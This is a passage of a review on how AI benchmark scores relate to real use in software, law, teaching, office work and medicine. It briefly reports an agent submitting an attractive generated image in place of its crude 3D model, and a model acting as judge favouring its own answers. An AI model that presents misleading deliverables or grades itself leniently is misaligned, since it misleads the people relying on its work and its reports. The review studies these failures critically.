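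The trial measured time unusually well, but it covered a narrow group of developers. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Both facts probably contributed to the slowdown, because the developers already knew where everything was and the AI lacked information about the projects' unwritten rules. Becker and colleagues say that people starting a small project or working in unfamiliar code could be much faster with AI. They also warn against generalising from the result, although people later cited the 19% figure in claims about AI as a whole.

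### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks. The estimated change in time was −18% for the original developers (95% confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (95% confidence interval −15% to +9%).

The minus sign in METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" means that the work took less time with AI, not more. A developer who needs 18% less time per task can finish about 22% more tasks in the same time, so the figure isn't an 18% rise in productivity. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, criticises online posts that presented the result as an established 18% productivity boost. Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect, and METR considers the estimates unreliable.

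The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join an experiment that required them to do about half their tasks without it. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they didn't submit some tasks, to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

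Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI cuts half of them to 50 minutes and makes no difference to the rest, so the average time with AI is 75 minutes and the true effect is −25%. Suppose the developer then holds back from the experiment 30 of the 50 tasks that AI would speed up. Of the 70 that remain, 20 take 50 minutes with AI and 50 take 100 minutes. The average with AI is now about 86 minutes, so even a perfectly run experiment would measure an effect of only −14%.

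Random assignment can't prevent this, because the developer chooses which tasks to submit before they are assigned. The comparison is still fair for the submitted tasks, but they no longer represent the developer's work. A drug trial would have the same problem if the patients most likely to benefit refused to enroll because they might get a placebo.

The comparison had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the longest of these tasks, the average time without AI looks shorter than it should. Recorded times also became less reliable because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept tasks they disliked.

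METR concludes that its figures probably underestimate the benefit of AI. This seems likely, but it assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, and the first trial showed that they can be badly wrong about its average effect. If AI would not have sped up the tasks they held back more than the others, the bias would be smaller. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work only with AI or only without it, but then people who depend on AI would have even more reason to refuse to take part.

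Surveys avoid the problem of refusal but depend on people's judgment of their own work. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's earlier trial measured a slowdown during a period that included March 2025. The survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time, so both results could be right. But METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the estimates, and its own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest ones.

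### More code but few extra releases

Another approach is to count what developers produce before and after they start using AI. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) did this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier.

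The estimates below are for developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool in the study, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work on their own. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project.

| Output | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
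| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The increase shrinks at each stage towards a finished product. Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the packaged versions that go out to users, rose by only 30%. AI's wordier code may explain part of the very large rise in lines of code, but it can't explain the gap between commits and releases. Demirer and colleagues suggest that people still have to review, combine and release the code, and that this work has not sped up nearly as much.

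Suppose a release takes ten days of coding and ten days of review and testing. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the release takes 11 days instead of 20, so the team can produce about 1.8 times as many releases. Even if coding took no time, the team could only double its output. Demirer and colleagues estimate how easily AI-written code can replace human effort at the next stage, measured by the elasticity of substitution. A value of 0 means the two are needed in fixed proportions, and higher values mean one can replace the other more easily. They estimate a value of 0.25, so extra code is of limited use without more human work. They describe the underlying model as highly stylised, so the general pattern matters more than the exact figure.

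The study was not a randomised trial, and developers may adopt a new tool just when they are about to do more work. To check for this, the researchers looked at two products without AI features. Commits rose sharply after developers adopted either product, but the increase disappeared for one and settled at 23% for the other. The increase settled at 109% after developers adopted AI agents that work alongside them, so a burst of work around the time of adoption is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

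The researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces. New apps have become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of them. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or people may need longer to discover them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, where AI could be more valuable.

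Output figures also don't translate directly into time saved. Epoch AI points out in a study of AI-assisted engineers that people without AI would build less or build something different. If someone uses AI to make a small tool that would otherwise have taken a week, they have saved a week only if they would have made the tool anyway.

Records from one software company show how human review can become a bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company, whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Average output more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests per developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

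Some of that rise might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. If one developer's output rises by 50% while those coworkers' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 / 1.1, an increase of about 36%. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and some other methods gave much smaller estimates. The company also had many new projects and did not limit AI spending, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

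The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers rose by only half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, AI systems reviewed about 84% of pull requests. The company may not be unusual, since interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that developers turn to AI for review as the number of pull requests grows.

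He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and the share of follow-up fixes after AI-written changes did not rise. But these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. METR's maintainers rejected many changes for problems that automatic tests had missed, so a company that replaces human review with automatic checks may be slow to discover such problems.

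The gains were also larger in newer projects. Output rose by about 44% in projects the company had started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase was not statistically significant. The newer projects used more modern technology, so their age may not be the reason. Still, the difference is consistent with METR's first trial, in which experienced developers working on large, mature projects were slower with AI.

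## What do tests in law, teaching and office work add?

The medical and software studies mostly measured people's work while they had the AI, using averages such as error rates and hours saved. Tests in other sectors have found problems that these measures can miss. In law, the harm from one false statement can outweigh the benefit of many good ones. In teaching, the harm may not appear until students have to work without the AI.

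### Legal research tools and false citations

In 2023, a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Legal publishers soon began selling research tools that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search system finds relevant documents in a legal database, and a language model writes an answer based on them, so the answer depends less on what the model learnt in training. LexisNexis advertised the linked citations in its tool as "100% hallucination-free".

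Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to three such tools between March and May 2024. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they couldn't select questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Some questions came from bar exam preparation, some concerned overturned cases or points on which courts disagree, and some contained a false premise.

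An answer counted as a hallucination if it included a false statement, or if it was true but cited a source that didn't support it. The US Constitution does protect same-sex marriage, for example, but an answer that cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, would be a hallucination. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. The rounded results were:

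| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate only because it rarely gave a complete answer. Almost half of its complete answers were hallucinations.

Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to be wrong. If each statement has a 2% chance of being false, an answer with 10 statements has an 18% chance of containing at least one false statement, and an answer with 20 has a 33% chance. A more thorough answer can therefore be less reliable overall, even if each statement is just as reliable.

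Many of the errors involved real cases. LexisNexis's advertisement could still be true in the narrow sense that its links led to real documents. Westlaw's tool described several rulings as the opposite of what the court had decided, and in one answer it stated that a Nebraska court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which is impossible. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. A lawyer can discover that a case is invented by looking it up, but has to read a real case to find out that it was misreported.

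These error rates are now out of date, and LexisNexis had already released a new version of its tool when the paper came out. The study was also closer to a benchmark than to a test in use, since no lawyer relied on the answers. But the grading was fairly consistent, with agreement between graders of 0.77. Physicians judging treatment errors in the first Penda study reached only 0.22 on the same scale, so the errors in this study were much less a matter of opinion.

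In a randomised trial of newer models, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) assigned law students to complete six legal tasks with a RAG tool called Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. Both systems improved the quality of the work, whereas in an earlier experiment GPT-4 had mainly saved time. Productivity rose on five of the six tasks, by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and by 34% to 140% with o1-preview. Students using o1-preview wrote deeper analyses but also submitted some invented material. Those using Vincent AI made about as many such errors as students without AI, which suggests that retrieval can control the problem when a trained person uses the tool.

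### Why a rare error can outweigh a better average

Courts have continued to receive invented citations. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with them, and it held more than 500 by the end of 2025. Many involve people who represented themselves. The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many such filings there are or how many invented cases went unnoticed.

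Even a very low rate of invented cases could matter. Suppose AI saves a law firm $300 on each brief, and a brief with an invented case costs the firm $50,000 in fines, refunds and lost clients. The firm comes out ahead only if fewer than 0.6% of its briefs contain one, because 0.6% of $50,000 is $300. A trial with 50 briefs would probably miss the problem. At a true rate of 0.6%, there is a 74% chance that none of the 50 would contain an invented case, and the trial would then show only the savings and the better writing.

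Lawyers can prevent this by checking every citation, but AI makes the check easier to skip. A lawyer who does their own research has normally read the cases by the time they write the brief. With AI, the brief can come first, and reading the cases becomes a separate job at the end.

Averages can hide severe errors in other work too. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the instructions from a 2016 statistics competition in which each entrant wrote a single program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. The model wrote 20 programs, each from scratch. Three failed to run. Eight did about as well as middling entries from the competition, whose entrants included teams of statisticians with PhDs. Two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, in a field where an effect of 0.8 standard deviations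 counts as large.

A benchmark that checked only whether the programs ran would have given the model 85%. The average error of the 17 working programs, about 19 billion standard deviations, would be just as misleading, since most had far smaller errors. A user needs to know how often severe errors occur and whether anyone would notice them. Any analyst who looked at an estimate in the billions would reject it. Another program's typical error was about 3 standard deviations, which is still far too large to be useful but easier to miss. The study covers one model and one task, and with only 20 programs it can't establish how common such errors are.

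### Practice scores and what students learn

Researchers can look for errors in a legal brief or a program by examining the finished work, but a student's homework may be perfect even though the student has learnt nothing. To find out what the student has learnt, researchers have to test the student again without the AI.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each session, a teacher went over a mathematics topic, and the pupils practised it, then took an exam without notes or computers. During practice, some pupils had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some had a tutoring version, and the control group had only their usual materials.

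Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Many had asked the chatbot for the answers. The pupils didn't think they had learnt less, just as the programmers in METR's first trial didn't notice that AI had slowed them down.

The tutoring version had instructions to give hints instead of answers, and teachers had supplied it with the solution to each problem and common mistakes. Its users scored 127% higher than the control group in practice, but the two groups' exam scores did not differ significantly. The redesign therefore removed most of the harm. A school that judged the two chatbots by practice scores would conclude that both were excellent for learning.

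The experiment can't separate the effect of the hints from that of the teachers' solutions, because the tutoring version had both. The solutions mattered because GPT-4 often got the problems wrong. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would probably raise practice scores, but pupils who copy correct answers still haven't practised. The exam came straight after the practice, so the study doesn't show whether the harm lasts or grows over a school year.

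AI can also help pupils indirectly, by advising a human tutor. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) reports a randomised trial of a tool that suggests to tutors what to say next during an online lesson. Pupils whose tutors had access to it were 4 percentage points more likely to master the lesson's topic. This figure includes any tutors who ignored the tool, so it reflects what a school would gain by providing the tool. Pupils of lower-rated tutors gained the most, at 9 percentage points.

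In this design the pupil never sees the AI and still has to solve the problem, which may be why the tool helped pupils learn. But the benefit was modest. The researchers roughly estimate that a full year of tutoring with the tool would raise scores on a standard test by 0.024 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 51st percentile, though they had not designed the trial to measure this. The tool costs about $20 per tutor per year, so even a small gain could be worth the money.

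### Customer support staff who learnt from the AI

Using AI at work doesn't have to weaken people's skills. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a software company. An assistant based on an early GPT model read each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet have it.

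Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents resolved about 30% more, and the quality of their work also improved. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. This is probably because the assistant had learnt from the company's best agents, so beginners gained more from its suggestions than experts, who already knew most of them. A trial of only experts, like METR's first trial of programmers, would have missed most of this benefit.

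The assistant sometimes broke down, which let the researchers test whether agents had learned from it. During these outages, agents who had used it were still more productive than before they got it, especially those who had followed its advice closely. The Turkish pupils who used the ordinary chatbot showed the opposite result, possibly because many of them copied answers, while the agents saw a good reply in context, decided whether to send it, and then saw how the customer reacted. The rollout wasn't a full randomised trial, but the agents didn't control the outages, so it is less likely that the most capable agents chose when to work without help.

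### How GDPval grades office work

Studies like this one take months and cover a single job. Two newer benchmarks are designed to cover many kinds of office and freelance work by comparing AI output with a professional's.

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Each task consists of a request, often with files, and the professional's finished work. In one, an account manager has to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment. Experts from the same occupation compare the model's work with the professional's, without being told which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they rate the model's work as better or equally good.

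In October 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6% on a public set of 220 tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, GPT-5.5 now scores 84.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 80.3%. Human graders agree with each other only 71% of the time, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

As with AI-written code, someone has to check the work, so a high score doesn't translate directly into time saved. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task themselves if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

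T = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's working time, R is the time for the review, w is the chance that the work is good enough, and H is the time the professional needs without AI. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a w of 0.39, so

T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the professional, but using it would make the professional only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% and the same review time, the speedup would be about 2.3 times. Even a perfect model could not raise it above about 3.7 times unless reviews became shorter.

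The formula leaves out the consequences of serious errors that the reviewer misses. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, so that is nearly 2 in every 100 tasks. In the overall score, a dangerous answer and a badly formatted slide both count as one loss.

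### How the Remote Labor Index grades freelance projects

AI looks much less capable on the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Its 240 projects include product animations, floor plans and music arrangements. Freelancers had completed most of the projects for clients on the platform Upwork. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished project. Three evaluators then compare the result with the freelancer's. The project counts as automated if most of them judge that a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and that it meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's.

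In October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. The evaluators found that 46% of the agents' deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. Some had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Newer models do much better. In the latest results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 automated 15.8% of the projects, Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Part of the improvement probably comes from giving the agents more time and better tools. According to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, the first agents had an hour per project and little relevant software. The latest ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a separate AI critic that checked their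 work before submission.

### Why the two scores are so far apart

GPT-5.5 matches or beats professionals on 84.9% of GDPval comparisons but automates only 6.3% of RLI projects, probably mainly because the two benchmarks test different types of work. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and the output is usually a document, spreadsheet or presentation. RLI projects mostly require images, video, sound or 3D models, which are harder for current AI models to make and check. The RLI projects that agents completed successfully in 2025 often involved audio editing, image generation, report writing or code for charts.

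RLI projects are also longer, taking freelancers 29 hours on average, compared with about 7 hours for GDPval tasks. On GDPval, models do worse on longer tasks. But on the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as human working time rose, so length alone can't explain the gap. For the same reason, the time horizons METR calculates for software, which assume that longer tasks are harder, don't apply to this kind of work.

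A project with many parts can fail because of one of them. For example, a client can't use an animation with a missing scene, though a grader comparing two reports may forgive a weak paragraph. If a project has 20 components and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, all 20 will be right in only about 12% of projects, assuming the errors are independent.

Both benchmarks are easier than ordinary work in one respect, because each task comes with a clear request and the files it needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the GDPval instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse and had trouble working out what to do. A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, mixes the relevant files with unrelated ones. Its tasks in banking, consulting and law take experts only about two hours, but the best model scored 30% in February 2026, when the best GDPval score was 74%. The messy files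 may account for only part of the difference, because the APEX-Agents developers designed their tasks to be hard for models. Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three benchmarks to make AI more useful for delegated tasks, but they don't think even very high scores would mean AI could replace whole jobs.

Scores also depend on the grader. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the RLI and adjusted it until it matched the human evaluators' results for four earlier models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, almost three times the human evaluators' score, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, more than twice their score. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, although its actual 3D model was crude. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still poor at using 3D software. The AI judge did rank the models in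 roughly the right order, so it could help track progress but not estimate how much work AI can do.

Even tests of similar office work can give opposite results on whether a new model is better. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval, which compares models with each other rather than with professionals. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The points work like chess ratings, so we would expect the older model's work to win about 56% of direct comparisons. On the company's test of projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files, GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 points higher, although its presentation was worse.

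## What are benchmarks good for, and what tests should follow them?

Researchers who agree that benchmark scores overstate how well AI systems perform in use still disagree about how to treat the scores. Some think benchmarks can identify promising systems but can never justify putting one into use. Others think the main problem is the failure to state what benchmarks leave out, rather than the benchmarks themselves. The debate is most developed in medicine, where a bad decision can hurt patients and a model may be obsolete before its trial ends.

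### The arguments against and for benchmarks

*Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts that benchmarks help developers improve their methods and filter models, but argues that a score should never justify using a system on patients, because many systems that were accurate on old records have failed in practice. It calls for more studies that follow patients forward in time. In another version of the paper, *Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI*, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues claimed that benchmarks fundamentally can't show whether a system is ready. The softer claim, that benchmarks often reveal very little about readiness, is easier to defend, since a hospital can learn something from a terrible score.

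The position paper also points out that some systems with modest benchmark scores have benefited patients. This counts against using benchmarks even as a filter, because a hospital that tries only the top scorers may miss a system that would have helped.

Computer scientist Deborah Raji and her colleagues argue in the journal NEJM AI that current benchmarks are a distraction, according to Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* Most studies test models' medical knowledge, and very few test whether a model can write prescriptions, summarise conversations or talk with patients, which is what hospitals intend to use it for.

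Raman and colleagues blame unstated assumptions rather than poor benchmark design. They argue that a test made of complete questions written by doctors does measure something, but that a clinic errs if it uses the test to choose a chatbot for patients without being told that patients will write different questions. This distinction is partly a matter of words. They estimate that a better benchmark could have recovered about half of the accuracy lost in the Oxford trial, so design must be part of the problem. They also make an exception for coding, where they think a test can represent real use. That seems too generous, since the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

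Defenders of benchmarks argue that they are practical because they are cheap, quick and repeatable. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) adds that clinicians understand the results immediately because they sat similar exams. Defenders can also claim only that the model with the higher score will do better in use, without claiming that the score predicts how well it will perform.

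A benchmark that ranks models correctly but misstates how well they perform in use can help a clinic decide which model to use, but not whether to use one at all. Suppose model A scores 90% on a benchmark and model B scores 80%. If both score 30 points lower in use, A still performs better, by 60% to 50%, and the benchmark ranked them correctly. But if A loses 40 points because it rarely asks patients questions, and B loses only 20, B performs better by the same margin.

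The evidence is mixed on whether benchmarks rank models in the same order as real use does. When Alaa and colleagues matched exam questions to real patients, Llama 3 overtook GPT-4. METR's maintainers agreed with the tests about which coding model was best, but GPT-5 fell from second place on the tests to joint last in the maintainers' ranking.

### Two studies with opposite winners

A disputed study in *Nature Medicine*, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2026), allows a more direct check because it ranked the same kinds of system by benchmark and by clinicians' ratings. It compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products made for clinicians. According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the researchers used 500 questions from MedQA and HealthBench,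 a newer benchmark from OpenAI, and a panel of three AI models assessed the answers. The general-purpose models outperformed the two clinical products.

The journal's reviewers objected that general-purpose models train on the answers to these benchmarks, and one saw fundamental flaws in the first version of the paper. The researchers responded by collecting 100 real questions from physicians. Twelve physicians then rated the answers, three to an answer, without knowing which system had written them. The general-purpose models won again, so in this study the benchmarks and the clinicians agreed on which type of system was better.

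Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the reverse. They took 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. In a blind comparison, 149 physicians saw two answers at a time to questions from their own specialty and chose the better one, or called it a tie. The main measure was the win difference,

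(wins − losses) / number of comparisons.

OpenEvidence had a win difference of +25 percentage points on accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 was at −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro was at −2.1, and GPT-5.5 was last at −21. OpenEvidence also came first for usefulness, completeness, source quality and how easily a physician could verify the answer.

Feng and colleagues suggest several reasons for the conflict. The *Nature Medicine* questions came from an organisation's own ChatGPT service, and doctors may ask ChatGPT and OpenEvidence different things. But this can't easily explain the whole conflict. General-purpose models won on HealthBench in the other study, yet Feng and colleagues also used 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence won on those too, by 14 points on accuracy. The choice of graders, the grading method or the versions of the systems probably also mattered.

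Feng and colleagues tested one of these possibilities by having GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Averaged over the five criteria, tau was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. For the three judges combined it was −0.07. That is equivalent to agreeing with the physicians on about 47% of pairs, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

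The disagreement is somewhat smaller than it looks from the figures. Four systems make only six pairs, and the physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equal on accuracy, so a judge who swapped those two made no serious mistake. The AI judges usually agreed with the physicians about which system was best. A panel of AI judges may therefore be able to identify a clear winner, but there is little reason to trust its ranking of the rest.

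The physicians' ratings have weaknesses too. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the participants. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.2% completed the evaluation, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence's advantage was smaller among physicians without accounts. Length also affected the ratings, since every system did well on accuracy when its answer was longer. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons.

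Feng and colleagues report that two physicians who rated the same pair were within one step of each other on the five-point scale about three-quarters of the time, but two people choosing at random would be that close 52% of the time. Agreement beyond chance was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the criteria and only 0.09 on the fifth.

OpenEvidence has called for the *Nature Medicine* study to be retracted. It claims that the researchers wanted access to its system for a competing product and published only after it refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, told Spichak that they had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by the results.

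Other benchmarks don't settle whether medical or general-purpose systems are better. In *BRIDGE* (2025), which tested 95 models on text from real clinical practice, the best medical model ranked 14th. *Medmarks* (2026) found that models did better on most of its datasets after medical training than before it. These results can both be true if developers usually build medical models from models weaker than the leading general-purpose ones.

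A benchmark ranking is most useful when one model is far behind the others. It is a poor way to choose among the leaders, because their order can change with the questions and the graders. A system that gives physicians the answers they prefer doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author of the position paper, told Spichak that there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' health.

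### How models get high scores

Stress tests change a benchmark's questions to find out what a score depends on. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, stress-tested six models on questions that combine a short case description with medical images. The researchers first removed the images. GPT-5's score fell from 81% to 68% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 87% to 83% on questions from another journal, *JAMA*. Most of the *JAMA* questions could evidently be answered from the text, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can read an image.

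The researchers then selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Guessing among the five options would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66% with the images and 38% without them. GPT-4o scored 3% without them, mainly because it often refused to answer. A doctor would want a system to refuse when it hasn't received the image, but the scoring rule counts a refusal as a wrong answer.

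To find out how GPT-5 was beating chance, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions. Without images, its accuracy dropped to 20%. The original options must have contained clues to the answer, perhaps because the model had seen the same questions online, or because certain diagnoses often appear together. With images, the same change raised its accuracy to 91%, since the unrelated options were easy to rule out. Scores on a multiple-choice test therefore depend heavily on how plausible the wrong answers are.

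In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. Some of the new images may have been harder to interpret, as the researchers acknowledge, but falls of more than 30 points in several models suggest that these models had learnt to associate particular questions with particular answers.

Shuffling the answer options gave weaker evidence. Without images, GPT-5 lost 5.7 points, or 10 questions out of 175. With images, it gained 4.6 points, which the researchers thought might be chance. The loss is only slightly larger, so it might be chance too. All the models lost accuracy without images, which is more convincing.

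Newer models did better than older ones even under the stricter conditions, though the gains were modest, so these tests don't show that progress on benchmarks is an illusion. But small changes to a question can still lower accuracy sharply. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". The questions required the same medical reasoning as before, but some leading models lost more than a third of their accuracy.

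Gong and colleagues reviewed 39 medical benchmarks from 2017 to 2025. They classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as a mixture. The leading models scored 84% to 90% on the knowledge tests and 45% to 69% on the practice tests. The researchers concluded that exam scores are a misleading guide to clinical readiness.

The contrast is useful, but subtracting one range from the other would be misleading because the tests have different tasks and scoring rules. The researchers didn't pool the results for the same reason. For example, a score of 70% for completing tasks in a simulated patient record and a score of 46% for naming difficult diagnoses measure different abilities. The review also cites a fairer comparison, in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written cases to 63% when the model had to hold a conversation with the patient.

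### What newer benchmarks can repair

HealthBench uses 5,000 conversations about health instead of exam questions. It grades the answers against criteria that 262 physicians from 26 specialties helped write. This fixes two faults of a test like MedQA, because the model has to write its own answer instead of picking one, and it can earn credit for asking a question or expressing uncertainty.

A score based on criteria needs careful reading, though. For example, an answer about chest pain might earn 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, and 5 points each for asking when the pain began, explaining the possible causes and using plain language. An answer that omits only the ambulance earns 15 of the 25 points, or 60%. The best HealthBench result in Gong and colleagues' review was also 60%, which doesn't mean the model would have handled 60% of patients safely or endangered the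 other 40%.

Other new benchmarks put models in simulated health records, where they have to find information and place orders. Feng and colleagues use questions that physicians asked at work, a further improvement on questions that researchers invent. But their set excludes follow-up questions and anything not in English, and an AI model lightly rewrote each question to protect privacy. The set also represents what physicians ask OpenEvidence, so it would be a poor test of a chatbot for patients.

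None of these benchmarks includes a person who has to do something with the answer, so none of them can measure uptake.

### Why so few systems get further

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* (Rudzicz, 2026) cites a count of 4,609 peer-reviewed papers on language models in clinical medicine from January 2022 to September 2025. Only 19 of them were prospective randomised trials.

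The number of AI medical tools that regulators have cleared doesn't show how many help patients. Handler reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical tools, but gives no figure for how many have been shown to improve patients' health. We also can't learn much about chatbots from the number of clearances, because an analysis cited by Gong and colleagues found no language models among 1,016 AI devices the FDA had authorised by 2024.

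One reason for the shortage is cost. Raman and colleagues reply that much of the early work needs only a small sample of conversations from the place where people will use the system. If patients there write much like the people who wrote the benchmark, a simpler evaluation will do; otherwise, the clinic learns of the difference before it pays for a trial. This is a good answer for the early stages, but it doesn't make a large trial that measures patients' health any cheaper.

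How much testing a tool needs also depends on what it is used for. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Harvard-affiliated research centre, regards OpenEvidence and UpToDate as reference works and told Spichak that nobody expects a reference work to affect patients' outcomes. A physician who looks up a drug dose can check the source. Rodman's argument would not apply to a system that chooses the dose, or to one whose answers physicians follow without checking.

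Small samples are a harder problem to solve. Penda's trial, with more than 9,000 patients, was still too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none. When the plausible effect is that small, researchers may have to settle for an intermediate outcome, provided earlier studies have linked it to health. A small study can still be worth running to detect large problems, such as a system users can't operate or an alert nobody reads.

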